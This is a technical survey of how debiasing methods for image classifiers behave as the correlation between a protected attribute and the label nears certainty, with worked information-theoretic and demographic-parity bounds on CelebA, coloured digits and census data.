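# Debiasing methods as the correlation between a protected attribute and the label approaches certainty

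## The task, the methods and how the strength of a correlation is measured

Debiasing methods train a classifier so that its predictions do not depend on some property, such as a person's sex or race, that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Most of the methods discussed here target neural networks that classify images. Many clearly outperform ordinary training when this correlation is moderate, but lose that advantage when it is almost perfect.

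A common test case is predicting hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with facial attributes. The network has to decide whether the person is blond. By the counts in *ExMap* (2024), the training set contains 24,267 blond people, of whom 22,880 (94%) are women. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network on this task in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its accuracy was 94.8% on the test photographs overall but 41.1% on blond men. Only 180 of the 19,962 test photographs show blond men, so getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

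Here the classifier should predict hair colour, the label (Y), without relying on sex, the protected attribute (A). Artificial test beds often use a harmless attribute instead, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. The usual names for the two kinds of training example come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the attribute classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong. Under the rule "women are blond, men are not", blond men and non-blond women are bias-conflicting. The conflict share, ε, is the fraction of the training set that is bias-conflicting.

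The representation (Z) is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input and that its last layer turns into a prediction. The baseline is the same network without debiasing, trained to minimise its average error, or loss, over all training examples. A balanced test set contains every pairing of label and attribute equally often.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, broke the baseline's test accuracy on CelebA down by group:

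| Group | Training photographs | Kind of example | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | aligned | 89.1% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | aligned | 99.3% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | conflicting | 47.2% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | conflicting | 95.1% |

The network does well on non-blond women, the largest group, even though they are formally "conflicting", and worse on blond women, who are "aligned". Liu and colleagues suspect that the errors on blond women come from the rarity of the blond label, which only 15% of the photographs carry. A rare label can therefore cause errors separately from the correlation with sex, and the two effects are easy to confuse when measuring how strong a bias is.

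### The families of method

The most direct approach is to strip the attribute out of the representation. The network minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, I(Z;A),$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss and I(Z;A), the mutual information, measures how much the representation reveals about the attribute. The constant λ sets how much accuracy on the training data to give up for less of the attribute. Nobody can compute I(Z;A) exactly for a large network, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. In LNL, the method of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, a second network tries to predict the attribute from Z, and training pushes the first network to change Z in whatever direction makes that prediction worse. A second network in this role is an adversary. BackMI, from Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual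 Information Backpropagation*, replaces the adversary with an estimator, which learns to tell true pairs of representation and attribute from pairs made by shuffling the attributes. The better it can tell them apart, the higher the estimate. The practical gain is that the estimator can train to convergence at every step, whereas an adversary that good would leave the first network almost no gradient to learn from. CSAD, by Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, computes separate features for label and attribute and penalises the dependence between them across examples as well as within each one. A red zero should then carry no trace of the pinks and rubies of other zeros either.

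An old objection to removing everything that gives away the protected attribute is that this removes useful information too. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a loan application. If the applicant's work history lists "nurse", a lender can guess the applicant's sex, but work history also matters to the loan. In the paper's experiment, the images of each of ten kinds of object were either 95% colour or 95% greyscale, and two adversarial methods lowered accuracy from the baseline's 88.5% to about 84%.

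Another family of methods looks for the training examples that a biased model gets wrong, rather than changing the representation. It relies on Nam and colleagues' observation that networks fit aligned examples early and conflicting ones late, provided the attribute is easier to learn than the label. Accuracy on coloured digits depended on this condition. With 99% of the training digits aligned, a network trained to name the digit scored 50% on a balanced test, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour, with digit as the misleading attribute, scored nearly 100% in both cases.

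Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side. The loss of the first gives extra weight to examples that it already classifies confidently, which exaggerates its bias. The second weights each example by

$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D},$$

where L_B is the biased network's loss on that example and L_D its own. An example that only the biased network finds hard gets a weight near one. JTT ("just train twice"), the method of Liu and colleagues, is cruder: train an ordinary network briefly, collect its mistakes, then train a new network that sees those mistakes many times over. On CelebA, one pass through the data and a factor of 50 worked best. The mistakes included 94.7% of the blond men, and accuracy on blond men, the baseline's worst group, was 47.2%, while JTT's accuracy on its own worst group was 81.1%.

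Neither method needs attribute labels for the training set, but JTT's result depended on having them for a validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, which does not require these labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 40.6%, and LfF's fell from 77.2% to 24.4%. Both methods also rely on the training set containing conflicting examples. If it has none, giving mistakes more weight only emphasises aligned examples that happened to be hard.

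If the attribute labels are available for training, one can use the groups directly. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \text{(average loss of model } \theta \text{ on group } g).$$

Group DRO alone did not improve worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at the baseline's 41.1%. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. Accuracy rose only when a strong penalty on large weights (86.7%) or early stopping (88.3%) kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A simpler related method is to sample rare groups more often, but it carries the same risk, because the network sees the same few photographs repeatedly and can memorise them.

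Domain-independent training, which Wang and colleagues proposed, keeps one shared representation but gives each attribute group its own final classifier. With colour and greyscale images, each training image updates only the classifier for its own group. At test time the method adds up the scores of both classifiers. It reached 92.0% on the colour and greyscale objects, the best of the methods they compared, although plain oversampling beat it on CelebA. In the hair task, if the training data contain no non-blond women, the classifier for women cannot learn a boundary between blond and non-blond hair.

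The remaining family of methods generates the missing examples. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, used a generative network to produce realistic faces and shifted its internal coordinates so that the additional training data were balanced for the protected attribute. However, the generator also has to be trained, and *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that image generators fitted to biased data reproduce its correlations. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast editing methods change hair colour and gender together. Such a method would turn a blond woman into a dark-haired man, producing another aligned example instead of a missing one.

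### Entropy and the strength of a correlation

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it. For a label that takes each value y with probability p(y),

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has zero. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Papers use both units, often without labelling them.

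The conditional entropy H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. It is the average of the label's entropy within each attribute group, weighted by group size. The mutual information, I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The same definition applied to the representation and the attribute gives the I(Z;A) in the penalty methods. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent, so it also captures nonlinear dependence.

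Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, use H(Y|A) as their measure of bias strength: the lower it is, the stronger the bias, down to zero when the attribute determines the label. Other authors state the conflict share, or the base-rate gap, meaning the difference between the two attribute groups in how common the label is. In a balanced binary case, where both labels and both attribute values are equally common, these convert exactly. Someone who knows the attribute is right about the label with probability 1 − ε, so

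$$H(Y \mid A) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

At ε = 10%, this is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. The label then occurs in 90% of one group and 10% of the other, so the base-rate gap is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε = 0.80.

| Conflict share ε | Conflicting examples per 10,000 | Base-rate gap | Conditional entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
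| 50% | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.469 | 0.325 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.90 | 0.286 | 0.199 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.98 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Near the bottom of the table, the base-rate gap hardly changes, even though the number of conflicting examples in the training set falls from a hundred to zero. Entropy is more sensitive there. Going from no conflicting examples to 0.5% adds 0.045 bits, while going from 10% to 10.5% adds only 0.016. None of these measures depends on the size of the dataset, but size affects how many conflicting examples a network has to learn from. Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has a conflict share of 5%, but only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

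Two other scales are hard to convert. Wang and colleagues report skew, the share of positive examples that belong to the more common attribute group, which averages 80% across CelebA's attributes. Because skew is calculated only among positive examples, it can be high even when the attribute predicts the label poorly. For blond hair, 94% of the positive examples in the training set are women, but only 24% of the women are blond. In the coloured digits of Kim and colleagues, each digit has its own average colour, and the experimenter sets the variance around it, from 0.02 (strongest bias) to 0.05. A zero in a slightly different shade of red is not a conflicting example, so converting the variance to a conflict share requires working out how far the digits' colours overlap.

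H(Y|A) is also flawed, because it falls when the label is rare, even if the label is unrelated to the attribute. Suppose 1% of men and 1% of women have some label. Knowing a person's sex then doesn't help predict the label, yet H(Y|A) is 0.081 bits, the same as for a balanced label with a 1% conflict share. CelebA has a milder form of this problem. About 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, which gives the H(Y|A) of 0.36 nats that Li and colleagues report for the original training set. But H(Y) is only about 0.42 nats, so knowing a person's sex removes roughly 0.06 nats, or 14% of the uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with their description of sex as a strong predictor of blond hair.

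In the table, 0.36 nats corresponds to a conflict share of about 12%, but counting blond men and non-blond women gives 45%, and the base-rate gap of 22 points would correspond to 39%. H(Y|A) is therefore hard to interpret for an unbalanced label without H(Y) beside it. *HSFM* (2026) describes a subset with a cleaner design, CelebA*, which has 5,000 training photographs in each aligned group and 100 in each conflicting one. Both labels and both sexes are equally common, so H(Y) is one bit and the H(Y|A) of 0.14 bits reflects only the correlation.

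### What chance means on a balanced test

On a balanced test set, a classifier can't raise its score by relying on the protected attribute or favoring the more common label. A classifier that labeled every CelebA test photograph "not blond" would score 87% on the ordinary test set and 50% on a balanced one. Liu and colleagues' baseline averages 95.6% on the ordinary test set, but about 83% when the four groups are weighted equally.

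A classifier can score 50% on a balanced binary test either by guessing or by relying entirely on the protected attribute. Guessing gets about half of the aligned examples and half of the conflicting ones right, while a classifier that has learned the attribute perfectly and nothing else gets all the aligned examples right and all the conflicting ones wrong. With ten digits and ten colours, relying only on the attribute gives 10%. Li and colleagues have a nearly pure case of this in Adult, a census dataset in which the label is income and the protected attribute is sex. After training with no conflicting examples, their baseline scored 50.59% on the balanced test and 1.19% on its conflicting half, which puts it at 99.99% on the aligned half and means it was predicting sex almost without error.

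## Proofs about removing the attribute from what a model learns

When the attribute predicts the label, any representation that predicts the label also contains some information about the attribute. Suppose that 99% of the blond people in a training set are women. A network that uses only hair, and classifies its colour perfectly, will still produce features that can be used to guess a person's sex. The penalty on I(Z;A) applies to this information too, so it discourages accuracy as well as bias. Two theorems measure this conflict, one in bits and the other in error rates, and both have short proofs.

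### The information bound

Li and colleagues prove that

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;A) + H(Y\mid A).$$

The left side is the information the representation contains about the label, which limits how accurate any classifier built on it can be. The right side is the information about the attribute left in the representation, plus the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. The inequality holds for any three random variables, so it does not depend on the network, the training method or the kind of data.

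The proof is one line:

$$I(Z;Y) \;\le\; I(Z;Y,A) \;=\; I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y\mid A) \;\le\; I(Z;A) + H(Y\mid A).$$

Z contains at least as much information about the label and attribute together as about the label alone, which gives the inequality on the left. The equality is the chain rule for mutual information. Its last term, I(Z;Y|A), is the information Z adds about the label once the attribute is known. Only H(Y|A) of uncertainty about the label then remains, so Z cannot add more than that. Li and colleagues give a longer proof, and its last line cites H(Y|X,A) > 0 where it needs H(Y|Z,A) ≥ 0, but the result is still correct.

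An exact version appears in the proofs of Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*. In the notation used here, it is

$$I(Z;Y) = I(Z;A) + H(Y\mid A) - I(Z;A\mid Y) - H(Y\mid Z,A).$$

Neither subtracted term can be negative, so dropping both gives the bound. The bound is an equality when both terms are zero, which happens if Z provides no information about the attribute beyond what the label provides, and if Z and the attribute together determine the label.

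The inequality is older than its use in debiasing. Privacy researchers treat A as a secret and study how much useful data one can release without leaking it, and *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022) contains the same bound. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) credits a 2017 paper by Calmon and colleagues with a version that uses the whole input X in place of the label. If Z is independent of the attribute, that version becomes I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A). *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives the condition for equality, which is that the input can be reconstructed exactly from Z and the attribute. Removing sex from a photograph can therefore preserve the pose, lighting and background but still remove most of the information about the label, because sex mostly determines the label.

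Under extreme bias, H(Y|A) = 0. If the representation also contains no attribute information, the bound gives I(Z;Y) = 0, so no classifier built on the representation can do better than guessing. This also follows without information theory, because the label is then a function of the attribute, and anything independent of the attribute is independent of every function of it.

Li and colleagues also estimated the three quantities on CelebA at many strengths of bias and found that the inequality held for every method. Since no dataset can violate the theorem, this result is only a check on their estimates.

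### The error bound under demographic parity

A classifier satisfies demographic parity if it predicts the positive label at the same rate in both groups. A representation that is independent of the attribute guarantees this, because the classifier computes its prediction from Z alone. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity

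$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|,$$

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ are their base rates, the shares of each group that truly have the positive label.

Let q be the rate of positive predictions, which parity makes the same in both groups. If 90% of a group is positive and the classifier calls only 50% of it positive, at least 40% of the group must be mistakes. In general, the error rate in group a is at least |π_a − q|. Adding the two groups gives

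$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |\pi_0 - q| + |q - \pi_1| \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|,$$

since going from π₀ to π₁ by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly.

The proof uses only the predictions, so it also applies to a method that leaves the representation unchanged and adjusts decision thresholds afterwards. The result doesn't depend on group sizes. At least one group must have an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more, but if that group is small, its errors may barely raise the overall error rate.

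Zhao and Gordon extend the result to approximate parity. If the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by Δ, their error rates must sum to at least the base-rate gap minus Δ. They tested this on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women had a high income, a gap of 0.197. An ordinary network had error rates summing to 0.275 and a Δ of 0.189. Adding an adversary lowered Δ to 0.032 and raised the sum only to 0.295, although the theoretical minimum rose from 0.008 to 0.165. The ordinary network already made enough errors that most of the extra parity could come from redistributing them. With ten times the weight on the adversary, Δ fell by just 0.004 more, but the sum rose to 0.360. That last increase does not follow from the theorem and seems to come from the training method.

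### What the bounds allow at a given correlation

In the balanced binary case, the base-rate gap is 1 − 2ε. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is the average of theirs. Under parity it is therefore at least ½ − ε, which caps accuracy at

$$\tfrac12 + \varepsilon.$$

That is 60% at a conflict share of 10%, and 51% at 1%.

Building a representation Z that reaches the cap is the easiest way to see why. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and ε = 1%, so that 100 are conflicting and 9,900 are aligned. Z records the correct label for all 100 conflicting examples. Those labels alone would reveal the attribute, because every blond person among them is a man. To hide it, Z also records the correct label for 100 aligned examples, half of them blond women and half non-blond men. Men and women are then equally common among the people recorded as blond, and also among those recorded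 as non-blond. Z is blank for the other 9,800 examples. A classifier gets the 200 recorded labels right and guesses the rest, getting about half of those right, for a total of 200 + 4,900 = 5,100 correct answers, or 51%.

The information bound gives a weaker cap. To convert bits into accuracy one needs Fano's inequality, which for a binary label is

$$h(\text{error rate}) \ge H(Y\mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Z;Y),$$

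where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the error rate is at most one half. With no attribute information in Z and ε = 1%, the representation reveals at most 0.081 bits about the label, so at least 0.919 bits of uncertainty remain. A coin with that much entropy lands on its rarer side about 33% of the time. The error rate must be at least that high, and accuracy can be at most about 67%. The same calculation at ε = 10% gives about 88%.

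Part of the difference between 67% and 51% comes from the information bound. Zamani and colleagues include a sharper bound for perfect independence, which is 2ε bits on balanced binary data. At ε = 1% that is 0.020 bits instead of 0.081. The representation in the example reveals exactly this much, since it gives the full label for 2% of the examples and nothing for the rest. The remaining difference comes from Fano's inequality. It would still allow about 58% accuracy with 0.020 bits, but only if the information were spread evenly, so that every prediction was slightly better than a guess, whereas here nearly all of the information is about 200 examples.

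Zamani and colleagues note that the information bound is also exact when the label determines the attribute. Suppose ten digits share five colours, two digits to a colour. A representation could then record only whether a digit is the lower or higher of the two that share its colour. This reveals nothing about the colour but carries one bit of information about the digit, which is all of H(Y|A).

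A real network may not reach even the cap of 51%. To build the representation in the example, it would have to identify everyone's hair colour and sex correctly from the image alone. For some inputs, requiring independence from the attribute removes all the information in the input. If a lender has only one yes-or-no fact about each applicant, and that fact correlates with sex, any prediction based on it must ignore it to be independent of sex.

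### A perfect classifier satisfies both bounds

Consider a network that predicts the label perfectly and records nothing else, so that Z = Y. It reveals H(Y) about the label and I(Y;A) about the attribute. The information bound then reads

$$H(Y) \le I(Y;A) + H(Y\mid A) = H(Y),$$

which is an equality at every strength of correlation, including the extreme. For the same classifier, the rates of positive predictions differ by exactly the base-rate gap, so Zhao and Gordon's minimum for approximate parity is zero. Neither theorem rules out an accurate classifier. Both rule out a classifier that is accurate and independent of the attribute on data where the label is not.

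The theorems can explain only some failures under strong bias, because the information bound only restricts a representation that contains less information about the attribute than the label does. On CelebA's original training set, the label contains only about 0.06 nats of information about sex, so the bound doesn't restrict a representation that contains more than that. Most methods that fail near the extreme don't come close to making the representation independent of the attribute. In Li and colleagues' measurements on faces and income records with no conflicting examples, the representation Z contained almost the same amount of information about the attribute as the baseline did.

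Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They stress that their bound limits only the best attainable performance, and that the baseline, which does not try to remove the attribute, also declines under strong bias. They say the baseline declines because so predictive an attribute is easy to learn. For the debiasing methods, they propose a trade-off. When H(Y|A) is very small, removing the attribute would lower accuracy so much that training, which usually puts more weight on accuracy than on removal, leaves the attribute in. This plausibly explains why the attribute stays, but not why accuracy on a balanced test collapses, because a representation that keeps the attribute information could also be the perfect one.

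### From the biased data to a balanced test

All the terms in each theorem refer to a single distribution, so if H(Y|A) is computed from the training data, it caps accuracy only on data with the same correlation. Researchers usually evaluate debiasing methods on a balanced test set, where H(Y|A) is one bit and the base-rate gap is zero, so neither theorem rules out anything there.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) base an impossibility proof on this difference. They divide the input into features of the underlying condition, such as the pixels of a skin lesion, and features of the attribute, such as skin pigmentation. They call removal effective if it takes out attribute information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the representation still contains everything in the input that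 helps predict the label at test time. An ideal learner keeps the attribute features only if they help predict the label in training, and removing them is harmless only if they don't help at test time. Removal therefore cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test data come from the same distribution.

This argument does not fit clearly written digits well. The shape of such a digit determines its label, so colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known, however strong the correlation, and the dataset is unbiased by Jones and colleagues' definition. Their conclusion still holds for these digits, but it follows from the information bound instead, because a representation that determines the digit cannot be independent of a colour that correlates with it.

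When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, the contradiction disappears. One can then ask how well a classifier could do on a balanced test if it satisfies exact parity on the biased data. Call the group in which the label is common group 1, and the other group 0. Let t₁ and t₀ be the true positive rates, the shares of positive examples that the classifier calls positive. Let f₁ and f₀ be the false positive rates, the shares of negative examples that it wrongly calls positive. Parity on the biased data requires

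$$(1-\varepsilon)\,t_1 + \varepsilon f_1 = \varepsilon\, t_0 + (1-\varepsilon) f_0,$$

which rearranges to

$$t_1 - f_0 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,(t_0 - f_1).$$

A balanced test weights all four pairings of label and attribute equally, so accuracy there is

$$\tfrac14\big[t_1 + t_0 + (1-f_1) + (1-f_0)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\big[(t_0-f_1)+(t_1-f_0)\big] = \tfrac12 + \frac{t_0-f_1}{4(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

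The difference t₀ − f₁ is at most 1, which it reaches when the classifier gets every conflicting example right. Exact parity on the biased data therefore allows a balanced accuracy of up to

$$\tfrac12 + \frac{1}{4(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Conflict share ε | Parity cap, biased data | Information cap, biased data | Parity cap, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 88% | 78% |
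| 5% | 55% | 80% | 76% |
| 1% | 51% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 50.5% | 62% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The representation with 200 recorded labels also reaches the balanced cap. It classifies all the conflicting examples correctly but only 50.5% of the aligned ones, for an average of about 75%. Oddly, it correctly classifies the hair colour of every blond man, though the training data contains few of them, and is close to guessing for blond women. Ordinary training would not produce such a classifier, and the cap is an upper limit on accuracy that does not predict what a trained network will reach.

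Still, the last column changes how one should interpret a method's failure or success. A classifier that relies only on the attribute gets 50% on a balanced test, and a method that also ends up at 50% has lost far more accuracy than exact parity requires. In the balanced binary case, a method trained at ε = 10% that scores above 78% on a balanced test cannot have made its predictions independent of the attribute on the training distribution, so any improvement in its accuracy did not come from removing the attribute completely.

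### Independence among examples with the same label

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of independence. Marginal invariance means that Z is independent of the attribute overall, as in the theorems above. Class-conditional invariance requires independence only among examples with the same label, so that I(Z;A|Y) = 0. In the hair task, this means the features of blond men must have the same distribution as those of blond women, and likewise for non-blond men and women, but the overall distributions for men and women may differ.

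Marginal invariance implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, meaning both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Both implications hold because the classifier's only input is Z.

Under equalized odds one can write t and f for the rates that the two groups share. Group a then receives positive predictions at the rate π_a t + (1 − π_a) f, and the difference between the groups is

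$$|\pi_1 - \pi_0| \cdot |t - f|.$$

When a classifier has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups, their rates of positive predictions differ by |t − f| times the base-rate gap. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves that this difference can't exceed the gap. The two are equal for a perfect classifier, with t = 1 and f = 0, and Zhao and Gordon's minimum error is then zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend aligning the groups within each label instead of overall. The formula also shows that if base rates differ, such a classifier can give both groups the same rate of positive predictions only when t = f, which makes its predictions independent of the label and so useless.

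If a classifier satisfies class-conditional invariance and the labels are equally common, its accuracy is ½(t + 1 − f), where t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate, whatever the correlation between label and attribute. A network that satisfies the condition exactly and scores 95% on biased data will therefore score 95% on balanced data. A network that only recognises sex cannot satisfy the condition if the data contain some conflicting examples, because it classifies every blond woman as blond and every blond man as not blond.

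The two conditions behave differently when the base rates change. Suppose a disease becomes more common in one group, but sick patients still look like earlier sick patients in that group, and healthy patients like earlier healthy ones. The distribution of Z for each pairing of label and attribute stays the same, so if the groups matched within each label before, they still match. Their overall distributions are mixtures of the features of sick and healthy patients, in proportions set by the base rates:

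$$p(z\mid a) = \pi_a\, p(z\mid Y{=}1, a) + (1-\pi_a)\, p(z\mid Y{=}0, a).$$

Parikh and colleagues point out that two mixtures that match can differ once their proportions change. The classifier with 200 recorded labels is an extreme example. On the biased data, it classifies half the men and half the women as blond. On a balanced test, it classifies all the blond men and about half the non-blond men as blond, or about 75% of men. It does the same for about half the blond women and none of the others, or about 25% of women. Enforcing parity on the biased data has therefore created a gap of about 50 percentage points on a test where men and women are equally likely to be blond.

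*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population unless it is constant. If a classifier does not give everyone the same answer, there are always some people in one group who receive one answer and some in the other group who receive the opposite answer. In a population made up equally of these two sets of people, the prediction coincides with group membership. Li and colleagues connect this result with their own extreme case, in which the label and the attribute coincide.

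Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds when one representation has to serve two tasks. If base rates differ between the groups in at least one task, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on the two tasks and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier built on it. This is because a perfect classifier for one task can also be applied to the other, where its error rates will usually differ between the groups. The theorem's statement omits a necessary exception for two tasks that are each other's reverse, such as "blond" and "not blond", since a representation that records only whether someone is blond serves both. The result does not apply to debiasing for a single task, where the designer knows the label.

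Class-conditional invariance also has drawbacks. Parikh and colleagues consider a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Matching the features of sick patients across groups then gives patients with different severity the same representation. Class-conditional invariance also generally conflicts with calibration within groups, the requirement that a predicted risk of 70% mean the same thing for men as for women.

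A more basic problem arises when there are two labels, two attribute values and no conflicting examples, because the label then also determines the attribute. All the blond people in the training set are women, so there are no blond men whose features could differ from theirs. Every representation therefore satisfies class-conditional invariance, even one that records only sex. The result about changing base rates doesn't help, because it assumes that the groups already match for every pairing of label and attribute that may appear later, and two of those pairings are missing from the training set.

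The constraint also weakens on the way to the extreme, if training enforces it through a penalty. At ε = 1%, the penalties on three simple representations are as follows, in bits:

| What Z records | Marginal penalty, I(Z;A) | Class-conditional penalty, I(Z;A\|Y) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label | 0.919 | 0 |
| The attribute | 1 | 0.081 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The marginal penalty is almost as high for the correct classifier as for the one that relies on the attribute, and it is lowest for a representation that records nothing. The class-conditional penalty is zero for the correct classifier. Both penalties are 0.081 bits higher for the attribute-only classifier than for the correct one. This difference is H(A|Y), which equals H(Y|A) in the balanced case. The ordinary log loss differs by the same amount, because predicting the label from the attribute alone, with the right probabilities,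 gives an average loss of H(Y|A), while knowing the label gives a loss of zero. At ε = 10% the difference is 0.469 bits. When the attribute determines the label exactly, the difference is zero, so neither the loss nor either penalty is lower for the correct classifier than for the attribute-only one. Li and colleagues suggest that future methods use unlabelled data from outside the biased set to relax their bound.

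## Proofs and calculations about what biased training data can teach

### When the attribute and the label coincide

In a training set without blond men or non-blond women, "predict hair colour" and "predict sex" give the same answer on every photograph. If hair and sex are the only relevant features, four classifiers fit this training set perfectly:

| Rule for answering "blond" | Blond men | Non-blond women | Accuracy on a balanced test |
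|---|---|---|---|
| Has blond hair | right | right | 100% |
| Has blond hair or is a woman | right | wrong | 75% |
| Has blond hair and is a woman | wrong | right | 75% |
| Is a woman | wrong | wrong | 50% |

Attribute labels do not help a training method choose between recognising hair colour and recognising sex, because the two label columns in this training set are identical. Swapping them to train a sex classifier leaves the file unchanged, so a method that uses only this file produces the same network for both tasks, apart from random variation between runs. If the network is right for one task on a photograph that breaks the correlation, it is wrong for the other, so its two accuracies on such photographs sum to 100%. A method can therefore succeed at hair colour only through some tendency that does not come from the data, and the same tendency makes it fail at sex. On the coloured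 digits of Nam and colleagues, the tendency was strongly towards colour.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Extreme bias is a clear example, because the held-out data also have no conflicting examples, so validation cannot distinguish the four classifiers. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that such cases need additional information about the task, and warns that a model may do well on shifted data by accident.

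D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained identically except for the random seed could behave very differently in deployment, and they treat this variation as a sign of underspecification. The variation may not appear when an attribute is as easy to learn as colour, because every run may end up relying on colour. The results would then look consistent even though nothing in the data favours it.

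In causal inference, the missing ingredient has a name, positivity or overlap. To estimate what a drug does for people over 80, one needs some people over 80 who took it and some who did not. Here, the condition is that every pairing of label and attribute has a probability above zero in the training data. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) relies on it to turn one distribution into another by reweighting. An example with label y and attribute a gets the weight

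$$\frac{p'(a\mid y)}{p(a\mid y)},$$

where p is the training distribution and p′ is the one that the researcher would like to have. For balanced data the numerator is one half. For blond men under extreme bias the denominator is zero, and there are no photographs to put the weight on anyway.

### How label errors can make the attribute the better predictor

In theory, if the labels contain no errors and the data are unlimited, the most accurate classifier scores 100% on a balanced test at any conflict share above zero. For each pairing of hair colour and sex, it predicts the most common label, and all blond men carry the label "blond", however rare they are. The incentive to find this classifier is small, though, because at ε = 0.5% a network that relies only on sex loses just half a percentage point of training accuracy.

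Label errors can remove even that incentive. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the intended feature, such as the shape of a digit, agrees with the recorded label with probability 1 − η, and the attribute, such as its colour, agrees with probability 1 − ε. Suppose also that, given the recorded label, the shape's disagreements have nothing to do with the colour's. When shape and colour point to the same label, the best prediction is obvious. When they point to different labels, there are two possibilities:

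- The colour is right and the shape is wrong, with probability (1 − ε)η.
- The shape is right and the colour is wrong, with probability (1 − η)ε.

The first is more likely exactly when ε < η. Below that threshold, the most accurate classifier follows the colour on every image, and above it, the shape. On a balanced test with the same rate of label errors, its accuracy therefore drops from 1 − η to 50% as soon as ε falls below η. With unlimited data, the best classifier for the training distribution would score as follows on the balanced test:

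| Conflict share ε | No label errors | 1% label errors | 25% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 99% | 75% |
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | undetermined | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, label errors remove the ambiguity at ε = 0. Colour follows the recorded label, so every mislabelled digit has a colour that matches its label and a shape that does not. The wrong rule, predicting from colour, therefore fits the data better than predicting from shape.

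Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a well-known test bed that is deliberately on the wrong side of the threshold, for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 25%. They coloured the images red or green to match the resulting label, with a conflict share of 20% in one training set, 10% in a second (15% overall if the two are equally large) and 90% in the test set. Ordinary training on both training sets reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A classifier that followed only colour would get 85% and 10%, and one that followed only the digit would get 75% on both.

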